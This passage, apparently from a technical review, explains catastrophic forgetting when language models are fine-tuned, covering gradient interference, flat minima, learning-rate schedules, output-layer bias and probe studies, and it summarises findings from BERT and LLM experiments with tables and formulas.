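When Wallat and colleagues trained BERT on the test facts themselves for ten epochs, it answered 87% to 99% of each set correctly, but its loss on ordinary text rose by 156%.

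### Counting question by question

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of count to generative models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They asked each model the same questions before and after a stage of training, and counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and incorrectly after. They call a change from incorrect to correct "backward transfer", although gains and losses can cancel out in the usual measure of that name.

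Here is an invented test of 100 questions:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong before training | 10 | 30 |

Accuracy is 60% both times because the model lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. The gains don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

In a multiple-choice test, some of these changes come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is

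$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

With four options and 60% accuracy, the 40 wrong answers imply about 13.3 lucky ones, since a guesser is wrong three times for every time it is right. To estimate the forgetting that is due to chance, they multiply this share by the error rate after training:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

This gives 13.3 × 0.4, or 5.3 questions. Subtracting it leaves 4.7 forgotten questions instead of ten, and the same correction leaves 4.7 gained.

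The correction may be too small. If the model still doesn't know the answers to the 13.3 questions it guessed correctly, it will get three quarters of them wrong the second time, not 40%. Guessing alone would then produce all ten losses. But a model that doesn't know an answer may favor the same option both times, which would make chance changes rarer. The corrected figures are therefore rough, especially when they are small.

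Harmon and colleagues used close to 100 subject tests to compare nearly 30 published models with the versions their developers had started from. They call forgetting low when it affects fewer than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

| Training stage | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst for culture and factual knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
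| Reasoning training of a model without instruction tuning | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except in written mathematics |
| The same, much data | Varies from model to model | Varies from model to model |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Reasoning training uses worked solutions or rewards for correct answers. Larger models generally forgot somewhat less, but no single factor explained the results among models given much reasoning data. The breadth of the data seemed to matter for these models. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains, while models trained only on code reasoning forgot a lot and showed few gains.

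A model can start getting a question wrong without losing the relevant fact. Harmon and colleagues examined individual errors and found that some models had become worse at following the required format. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue with program code. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. Forgetting after further pretraining looked large when the researchers gave the models only instructions, but much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. The count therefore measures what a model gets right under a particular prompt, which may be less than the knowledge it retains.

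### Losses beyond facts

A model can keep its knowledge and still behave quite differently. Thede and colleagues' legal model lost robustness across languages while its knowledge score held steady. The team ran the same tests on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on legal or medical data and measured what it could do when prompted well, what it did by default, and how reliably it followed instructions.

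Instruction tuning caused the largest changes. The table shows each family's average change from the starting model after instruction tuning on the legal data.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Points covered in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
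| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest drop in robustness across languages was 29.4%, in the Llama models. Gemma hardly changed on that measure, but it refused far more often when a request left out information, so its rate of attempting such tasks fell by 54.9%.

Thede and colleagues count all of these changes as forgetting, which is a broad use of the word. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers without emojis, and refusing an incomplete request can be sensible. The researchers acknowledge this and note that models whose default behavior changed a lot often kept their underlying abilities. The losses in instruction following and across languages are harder to defend as a change of style.

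Preference optimization caused much less forgetting than instruction tuning. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The loss function compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, which discourages large changes. When the researchers matched the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the learning rate, preference optimization lowered scores by 2.7% on average, while instruction tuning lowered them by as much as 12.7%.

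Preference optimization could also reverse some of the damage. Applied to the Llama models after instruction tuning, it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and turned the 14.1% drop in points covered into a 4.8% gain. But it had drawbacks, including a 7.1% decline in how well the Llama models refused unsafe requests.

These models had some protection against forgetting. Their developers had already instruction-tuned all seven, and half of the examples in the new instruction data were general rather than legal or medical. But the general examples may not have helped much. When Thede and colleagues removed them from the legal data, the models lost more of some abilities and less of others.

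Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones in these tests, although they lost less accuracy in citing sources. Harmon and colleagues found a different pattern, and Luo and colleagues had earlier reported that forgetting increased with size among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

### Why large models rarely lose everything

Forgetting was selective in all the studies. How much a model loses depends on what it learns next, and gains elsewhere can hide the losses in an average. The size of the effect differs between studies, partly because the BERT stream is an unusually hard test. While the model trains on Yahoo, the correct answer is always one of Yahoo's ten classes, so every update pushes down the scores of the other 23. A generative model answering a multiple-choice question is given the options, so it doesn't have to choose among labels from every task it has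 learned. The question-answering results support this explanation, since the same BERT model, trained the same way, lost far less when there were no new classes.

The studies also test different kinds of memory. The BERT stream measures skills the model learned in one pass through a single dataset. Studies of generative models mostly measure abilities from pretraining and earlier instruction tuning, which the models learned from far more text. BERT itself did better when tested on knowledge from pretraining. Even the worst model in *BERTnesia* kept almost half of the facts it had known.

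Training is often gentler as well. Thede and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for instruction tuning, one thirtieth of the rate in the BERT stream, and mixed in general data. Harmon and colleagues studied published models, and developers are unlikely to publish a model that has collapsed. None of these studies compared BERT with a large generative model under the same training, so the effect of size alone is unclear.

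Large generative models can still forget heavily when the training is narrow, as the code-reasoning models did. Harmon and colleagues reviewed earlier work and rated forgetting as high in most studies that fine-tuned generative models on a sequence of tasks. In one of those studies, scores on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell by about 10%.

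## How weight updates for new data damage old abilities

Each fine-tuning step lowers the loss on new data by moving weights that the model also uses for older tasks. How much this harms an old task depends on the slope of that task's loss at the current weights and how sharply the loss curves around them.

### Conflicting gradients

The old task has a gradient too, $g_{\text{old}}$, even though the training program no longer computes it. A step on new data changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, so if the step is small, the old loss changes by about

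$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Take a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and an old gradient of (2, 1):

| New gradient | Dot product | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | +0.5 |

If the gradient on the new data is (1, 1), training on that data also improves the old task. If the gradient is (−3, 1), training increases the loss on the old task because it raises the first weight, which should be lower for that task. This conflict is called gradient interference.

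In BERT experiments by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, accuracy on Amazon reviews held up after training on Yelp reviews but not after training on Yahoo questions. Interference may explain the difference, because two sets of reviews with the same rating labels should produce gradients that point in mostly the same direction, although the researchers did not measure this.

### Steep and shallow directions

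The dot product can't be the whole explanation. A model that has just finished learning a task is near a minimum of that task's loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no forgetting, whatever the new data is. What matters near a minimum is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away. If $w^*$ is the minimum and $d$ the displacement from it, then

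$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(w^*+d)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(w^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}H\,d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix that contains the curvature in every direction. Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The rise in the old loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(100\,d_1^2 + d_2^2)$.

| Move | Distance | Rise in old loss |
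|---|---|---|
| First weight by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second weight by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Second weight by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the loss rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability of the correct answer drops from about 0.90 to 0.55. Moving the second weight the same distance raises the loss by only a hundredth as much, and that weight would have to move ten times as far to do the same damage. The distance between the fine-tuned and the original weights is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for reducing forgetting, uses the same formula to restrain weights more strongly in directions where the loss rises steeply.

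The damage also accelerates. Once the weights have left the minimum, the gradient of the old loss is no longer zero, so further steps in the same direction raise that loss faster. If the first weight moves by 0.1 in ten equal steps, the first step raises the old loss by 0.005 and the last by 0.095.

At a flat minimum, where the curvature is low in every direction, a given weight change should raise the old loss less. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction, the rise is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert d\rVert^2$. The actual rise can be much smaller. In the example, the bound is 0.5 for every move of length 0.1, which is a hundred times the actual rise when only the second weight moves.

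### Pretraining and flat minima

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023) asked whether pretrained models forget less because their minima are flatter. They trained two copies of a network on the same sequences of tasks, one starting from pretrained weights and one from random weights. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million weights, for text and ResNet-18 for images. The tests were task-incremental, meaning they told the model which task each example came from.

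To measure sharpness, they searched a small region around each minimum for the highest loss they could find and compared it with the loss at the minimum. Because such a search can be inaccurate, they limited it to 100 random directions. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and sharpness on their scale, where lower means flatter. They used regions of different sizes for text and images, so sharpness values can't be compared between the two.

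| Task sequence | Forgetting, random start | Forgetting, pretrained | Sharpness, random start | Sharpness, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Yahoo topics in five pairs | 26.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Five image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 image classes in five groups | 23.7 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Pretraining reduced forgetting in every sequence. On the five text datasets, the pretrained models averaged 77.7% accuracy immediately after learning each task, compared with 73.6% for the models that started from random weights, so having learned less to begin with doesn't explain why they forgot less.

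Mehta and colleagues also plotted the loss on the first task as training continued on later ones. On the image datasets, the pretrained and randomly initialized networks moved about equally far from the minimum they had reached on the first task, but the pretrained network's loss on that task rose much less. The two-weight example shows how this can happen.

Flatness is a less convincing explanation for text. On the five text datasets, pretraining cut forgetting by more than half but lowered sharpness by only 13%. This reduction grew to 40% when the researchers doubled the size of the region they measured, so the result depends partly on the method. They also measured sharpness along a hundred random directions out of 66 million, which may miss the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

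The researchers then tried to make the minima flatter with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favors regions where nearby weights also have low loss, but it takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

SAM reduced forgetting from 13.6 to 9.5 points in BERT-base and from 10.2 to 6.9 in BERT-large on the five text datasets, without lowering accuracy on newly learned tasks. On a harder sequence of 15 text tasks, it reduced forgetting in RoBERTa from 21.0 to 15.4 points. But RoBERTa's accuracy right after learning each task also fell, from 75.1% to 72.1%, so it had less to forget. Results varied by several points between task orders.

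Experiments with SAM don't establish the cause either. In image networks that started from random weights, SAM lowered both forgetting and sharpness, as expected. In pretrained networks trained on the five image datasets, it lowered forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points while measured sharpness stayed at 0.1, so something other than flatness, at least as measured here, must have helped.

The best evidence that flatness reduces forgetting comes from an experiment by Mehta and colleagues. They pretrained image networks to recognize house numbers, using SAM for some and a method designed to find sharp minima for others. Both kinds were about equally accurate (92.0% and 92.4%), but the largest curvature was 339 in the flat networks and 1,417 in the sharp ones. They then trained both kinds on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks. The flat networks forgot 4.3 points on average and the sharp ones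 7.6, though the standard deviations across task sequences were as large as the averages. Flatness therefore probably reduces forgetting, but no comparable experiment shows how much of the benefit of pretraining it explains in language models.

### The learning rate

Developers have little control over a pretrained model's curvature, but they can choose the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many reports of severe forgetting come from learning rates that were too high. One of their two datasets was MedCalc, in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a medical quantity such as a risk score. They fine-tuned three models on about 10,000 worked solutions, then tested them on new MedCalc problems and on general skills such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. Scores below are percentages.

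| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

The higher learning rate raised the score on the medical task by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. The lower rate did not always prevent forgetting, and in some tests Lin and colleagues saw a noticeable loss on the target task.

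They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, a limit on how much a model can forget while it improves by a fixed amount $\Delta$ on the new data:

$$\text{rise in old loss} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$, which shrinks with the learning rate, is the size of a single update to the model's predictions, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so a low learning rate can't guarantee that a model forgets nothing.

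According to the same analysis, the highest safe learning rate falls as the training answers contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Short labels contain few such tokens, which may explain a result on the second dataset, where models judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. When the researchers trained models on the labels alone, without written reasoning, the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one.

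The MedCalc comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the models trained at the higher rate had also learned slightly more on average. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) controlled for this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests. Their internal vectors had also rotated further from those of the original model.

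To see why, Rofin and colleagues took individual steps from early in training and measured the loss and the rotation at points along the line from the weights before the step to the weights after it. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the improvement in loss tapered off. Large steps therefore cause more drift for each unit of improvement. The same happened when they kept the learning rate fixed and started from a model with higher curvature. They suggest that the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining produces such models.

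The comparison uses the loss on the training examples, so it can't show which rate best balances forgetting against accuracy on new examples of the task.

### What a low rate costs

A low learning rate usually means longer training. If the gradients stayed the same, a rate five times lower would need five times as many steps to move the weights equally far. A run that stops earlier may not learn the task.

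Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. A low fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models learned far fewer of the facts. They then tried a rate that changes with the training loss. In the table, "general" is the average change in points on four tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

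| Training | New facts, Qwen3-4B | General, Qwen3-4B | New facts, Llama-3-8B | General, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard rate | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The low learning rate probably worked better on MedCalc because its worked solutions consist mostly of tokens to which the models already assigned high probability. Pretraining doesn't make an invented author's birthplace likely, so the weights have to change more. More training steps might have narrowed the gap.

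The loss-adaptive schedule follows from the first-order formula. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths. Prashant and colleagues showed that, for the cross-entropy loss, the length of the new gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. The main term in their limit on how much one step can raise the old loss is therefore proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$. To keep this product constant, they set

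$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}}$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a running average of recent training losses. A loss of 4 halves the base rate and a loss of 0.25 doubles it, up to a fixed maximum. The model thus takes small steps while it is still getting most of the new material wrong and larger ones later. The usual schedule does nearly the opposite, with its highest rate soon after the start. Caution at the start also makes sense given the results of Rofin and colleagues, who found that the rotation of the internal vectors was fastest in the first steps.

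Across three kinds of training data and two models, the schedule reduced the combined drop in general test scores from 61.9 points to 3.9. After learning the invented authors, Qwen3-4B still scored 2.6 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, compared with 13.9 points lower after standard training. Its reported confidence also matched its accuracy less well than before.

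The theory only partly explains this success, because it assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used a version of Adam. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a high loss doesn't necessarily lead to large steps. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the schedule works as well on larger ones.

### Where the first-order account breaks down

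Lowering the learning rate can reduce forgetting even if nobody can predict which facts a model will lose. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to make such predictions. In most of their experiments, they taught a model invented facts, picked 64 to protect, and then trained it on new ones for 40 steps. In others, they protected true facts the model already knew. They used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and they fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

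Researchers tracked a margin for each protected fact, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. The model has forgotten the fact when its margin falls below zero. The researchers nudged the weights slightly in eight directions, measured how much each margin moved, and used these measurements to predict, to first order, how other small nudges would change the margins. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 at the lowest learning rate.

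Yet five forecasts of forgetting based on this approach failed. The straight-line approximation was very accurate for small weight changes, but forgetting took much larger ones. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one on which the researchers had checked their predictions.

Su and Zhang then set a more modest goal. Because the order of the training examples is random, a fact may survive one run and not another, and they looked for an upper limit on the probability of losing it. They made one reference run and recorded $a$, the smallest value of the fact's margin during that run (less a small safety allowance). They also calculated $R$, a limit on how far the margin could shift because its responses to nudges change during training. If $R$ is smaller than $a$, the limit is

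$$P(\text{forgotten}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V+c\,(a-R)/3\right)}\right)$$

where $V$ is the estimated variance of the margin due to the random order and $c$ is the most that a single step can change it. With $a = 1$, $V = 0.08$ and $c = 0.05$, for example, an $R$ of 0.2 gives a limit of about 3%, and an $R$ of 0.5 gives 24%. The researchers counted a fact as safe if the limit was below 5%.

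They tested the formula in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 new runs in each. They also tested a simpler version that ignores changes in the responses by setting $R$ to zero.

| | Full formula | With $R$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Facts counted as safe | 23.8% | 81.0% |
| Combinations in which it failed | 0 | 14 |

In more than 34,000 checks, no run lost a fact that the full formula classified as safe. The simpler, first-order version failed on 34 facts. For every one of them, $R$ was at least as large as $a$, meaning that changes in the responses were large enough to use up the fact's whole margin. These changes come from curvature, because gradients change as the weights move.

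A large $R$ is a warning sign, but most facts with $R$ above $a$ survived every run. The full formula excludes every fact above that threshold, so it can identify fewer than a quarter of the facts as safe. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after seeing many of the results. In 43 later combinations set aside to test the pattern, the full formula held every time. The simpler formula failed on only three facts, too few to confirm where failures occur.

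The mathematical guarantee covers only the simplified model of the margins, so the method's success on real models is an experimental finding. The measurements for one 40-step run also take about as much compute as 38 such runs. The method does not yet apply to most fine-tuning, which uses Adam, because with Adam the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

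## Forgetting in the output layer

When a classifier learns new classes, its output layer can stop predicting the old ones even if the layers below still separate them. Much of the forgetting measured in BERT and small GPT-type models happens this way, and the arithmetic of a single training step explains why.

### How training pushes old classes away

The layers below the output layer turn a text into a vector $h$, its representation. The output layer has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. It computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

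$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its gradient for the vector of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c]\right)h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct class's vector therefore moves toward $h$, and every other class's vector moves away from $h$ by $\eta\,p_c\,h$.

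When the data contain examples of every class, training pulls each class's vector toward texts of that class and pushes it away from other texts. If a class is absent from the new data, every step pushes its vector away from the current text. This also lowers the class's score on old texts, because a model's representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions, as Zheng, Qiu and Ma found in *Learn or Recall?* (2023).

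This invented example has two classes and a frozen model, so only the output layer can change. The old text has the representation (2, 1) and the new text has (2, −1). The old class starts with the vector (0.5, 1) and the new class with (0, 0). Training uses only the new text, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Steps on the new text | Old class's score on the old text | New class's score on the old text |
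|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

After 14 steps, the model assigns the old text to the new class, although its representation of that text has not changed. The fall in the old class's score and the rise in the new class's score each account for half of the shift.

Liu and Huang (2023), in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, describe both effects in BERT. They froze the model and trained only the classification layer on successive groups of entity, event and relation types, so nothing else could cause forgetting. The layer alone caused significant forgetting.

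The gradient also helps explain why forgetting looks much milder in task-incremental tests. Training on new data lowers the scores of all the old classes but may not change their ranking within each task, and a task-incremental test depends only on that ranking.

### Testing the layers below

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can still separate the classes of an old task using the model's representations. The researcher freezes the model, discards its output layer, trains a new single-layer classifier on the old task's training data, and measures its accuracy on the old task's test data.

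In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) applied this test to the stream of five datasets on which BERT's accuracy had collapsed. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the datasets in sequence without replay, then trained a new probe for each dataset. Average probe accuracy ranged from 75.2% to 76.8% across the four dataset orders, compared with 78.9% for joint training.

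A probe can also do fairly well on a model that has never seen the task, so these scores need a baseline. Probes on BERT before any fine-tuning averaged about 61%. The table shows one of the four orders, with the datasets in the order BERT learned them.

| Dataset | Probe before fine-tuning | Probe after all five datasets | BERT fine-tuned on this dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 86.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
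| Yahoo | 51.2% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| AGNews | 80.0% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Amazon | 42.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Yelp | 43.4% | 63.0% | 62.8% |

BERT's representations remained nearly as useful as those of a model trained on one dataset, except on Yahoo. Fine-tuning on Yahoo alone added 24 points, but only 13 of them remained at the end of the sequence.

The probes also had an easier problem than the original classifier, because each chose among the classes of a single dataset rather than all 33 classes. Tao and colleagues therefore distinguish intra-task forgetting, in which a model confuses classes within a task, from inter-task forgetting, in which it confuses classes from different tasks. Mixing up sports news and business news is intra-task forgetting, while taking a news article for a product review is inter-task forgetting. They found little intra-task forgetting but a lot of inter-task forgetting.

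When BERT was trained on AGNews and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews, its representations of the news articles rotated into the region that the reviews occupied, so the classifier labeled them as reviews. But the representations rotated more or less together. Articles that had been neighbors before the training on reviews mostly stayed close, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.84 depending on the class and the number of neighbors considered, and a new classifier could still separate the news topics.

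Replaying a few old examples turned the news representations back toward their class vectors, while the class vectors hardly moved. This kind of forgetting is a mismatch between the representations and the output layer, and a change in either can cause or repair it.

### Freezing the old classes

Zheng and colleagues found an even wider gap between the accuracy of a model's own answers and that of its probes. One of their datasets, CLINC150, contains requests to a digital assistant in 150 classes, which they split into 15 groups of ten. They fine-tuned GPT-type models on one group after another. Accuracy on all the classes learned so far fell from about 98% after the first group to about 10% after the last, compared with the 6.7% that a model would score if it recognized only the last ten classes.

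Probe accuracy hardly changed after the second group. The probe on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, scored 91% at the end. It chose among all 150 classes, so a new output layer could distinguish classes in different groups as well as classes in the same group.

Zheng and colleagues then examined the original output layer and found that the angles between the old class vectors and the average representation of each class had changed a lot since the model learned them. This is expected, because the gradient pushes the vectors of absent classes away from the current representations. Vector length did not explain why the model favored new classes, since their vectors were not longer than those of old classes.

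They tested the explanation by freezing different parts of Pythia-410M. FewRel, the second dataset below, is for classifying how two things named in a sentence are related, and has 80 classes in eight groups. The scores are accuracy over all classes at the end of training.

| Frozen part | CLINC150 | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Everything below the output layer | 6.1% | 7.5% |
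| Old class vectors | 64.3% | 33.5% |
| Both | 62.7% | 33.6% |
| Both, after fine-tuning on the first group | 76.0% | 46.1% |
| The same, with vectors reserved for future classes | 84.5% | 62.0% |

Protecting everything except the output layer did not help, while protecting only the old class vectors raised accuracy on CLINC150 tenfold. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because the model had no old data to relearn from.

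The last two rows are versions of a method that Zheng and colleagues call SEQ\*. It fine-tunes the whole model briefly on the first group (one epoch for BERT, three for GPT-type models) and then freezes it. For each later group, it trains only the new class vectors.

New classes can outscore old ones even when the old vectors are frozen, because the new vectors can grow longer. When SEQ\* has no stored old examples, it therefore usually scores a class only by the angle between its vector and the representation. With ordinary scores, the version without reserved vectors reached only 19.1% on CLINC150. Reserving a vector for every future class at the start also helps, probably because training on the first group pushes those vectors away from that group's texts, but the developer has to know the number of classes in advance.

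Zheng and colleagues compared SEQ\* with more than 20 methods. The table shows results for Pythia-410M on five text datasets, comparing SEQ\* with the best of six methods in which the model writes imitations of old examples and trains on them.

| Dataset | Sequential fine-tuning | Best of six other methods | SEQ\* | SEQ\* with reserved vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and question topics | 19.7% | 74.5% | 50.8% | 70.6% |
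| CLINC150 | 9.3% | 47.1% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions) | 14.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% | 67.1% |
| FewRel | 13.4% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| TACRED (relations) | 12.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 44.3% |

On CLINC150, SEQ\* also trained only about 10,000 weights per group, compared with roughly 400 million for the other methods, and took 24 minutes instead of 68 to 199.

When BERT was used to label names in text, SEQ\* scored 67.4 on OntoNotes5 and 72.5 on I2B2, while the best of ten other methods scored 58.1 and 49.1. On Few-NERD, SEQ\* scored 28.2, below the best other score of 34.7. Few-NERD has fine-grained types such as airports and hotels, which BERT may not have learned to separate in pretraining, and a frozen model can't learn to do so later. The news and question topics caused a similar problem, because "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" belong to different groups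 but overlap in meaning.

### Recoverable or retained

A probe measures what a classifier trained on all the old data can recover from a model's representations, which is not the same as what the model kept. On CLINC150, the probe on Pythia-410M scored 91.1% both before the model had trained on any of the 15 groups and afterwards. The score would have been the same if the model had learned nothing, so its stability is weak evidence of memory.

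The FewRel results are more informative. Probe accuracy rose from 52.2% before the sequence to 77.4% after it, so fine-tuning produced a lasting improvement in the representations. But most such gains come from adapting to the kind of task, which may happen while the model trains on the first group, so they don't prove that it remembered particular classes. The same doubt applies to part of the gain over untouched BERT that Tao and colleagues found.

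Some datasets are also too easy for a probe to be a useful test. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with random initial weights through the sequence and still got high probe accuracy on CLINC150, but pretraining made a considerable difference on FewRel.

In image networks, a probe can be more accurate than the model ever was, so its accuracy can't be read simply as what the model retained. In an experiment from *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero. A new classifier on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%, but probes on earlier layers reached up to 66.9%. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that a linear correction to image representations restored most of the lost accuracy, though for nearly every training method some of it stayed lost.

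Language models do lose some information from their representations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four models on sequences of four or six tasks and tested their general knowledge of language with probes on the top layer (*Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*). Four tests concerned syntax, such as whether two neighboring words had been swapped or whether the subject was plural, and three concerned meaning, such as whether two sentences were paraphrases. The table gives the average drop in probe accuracy over each sequence, relative to the original model, with ranges covering six sequences.

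| Model | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.0% to 6.5% | −1.0% to 1.8% |
| DistilBERT | 13.2% to 19.3% | 8.9% to 11.1% |
| ALBERT | 12.0% to 21.8% | 7.4% to 13.0% |
| RoBERTa | 17.2% to 20.0% | 8.4% to 11.3% |

BERT lost little, but the other three lost a lot, so results on BERT alone may make representations look more durable than they usually are. The probes had several layers and could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss, so the losses are harder to attribute to a weak probe. But BERT changed mostly in its upper half, as Wu and colleagues also found by probing it layer by layer, so a probe on the top layer may overstate how much the whole network has lost.

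Losing this knowledge made models slightly worse at learning new tasks. Models in the middle of a sequence scored 0.4 to 3.3 points lower on new tasks, on average, than fresh copies did. The order of tasks also mattered. Training BERT on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, restored much of the syntactic knowledge that earlier tasks had removed.

Replay raised BERT's final accuracy from 47.8% to 67.6% in one task sequence, but Luo and colleagues found that BERT lost more syntactic and semantic knowledge with replay than without it. Accuracy on old tasks is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a model's representations are intact or damaged.

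### Words missing from the new text

A GPT-type model's output layer works like a classifier whose classes are tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the gradient on that vector has the same form as in a classifier. If a developer trains an English model on Korean text, most English tokens are almost never the correct next token, and every prediction pushes their vectors away from the current representation.

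These pushes should be tiny, because the model soon gives absent tokens very low probabilities. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that the Adam optimizer makes them large. After bias correction, Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is the running average of the gradient, $v$ that of its square, and $\epsilon$ a small constant, normally 0.00000001. If a weight's gradient is always about the same, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are nearly equal in size. Their ratio is then close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient is, and the weight takes almost a full step every time. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in $m$, but the gradients for absent tokens mostly point the same way.

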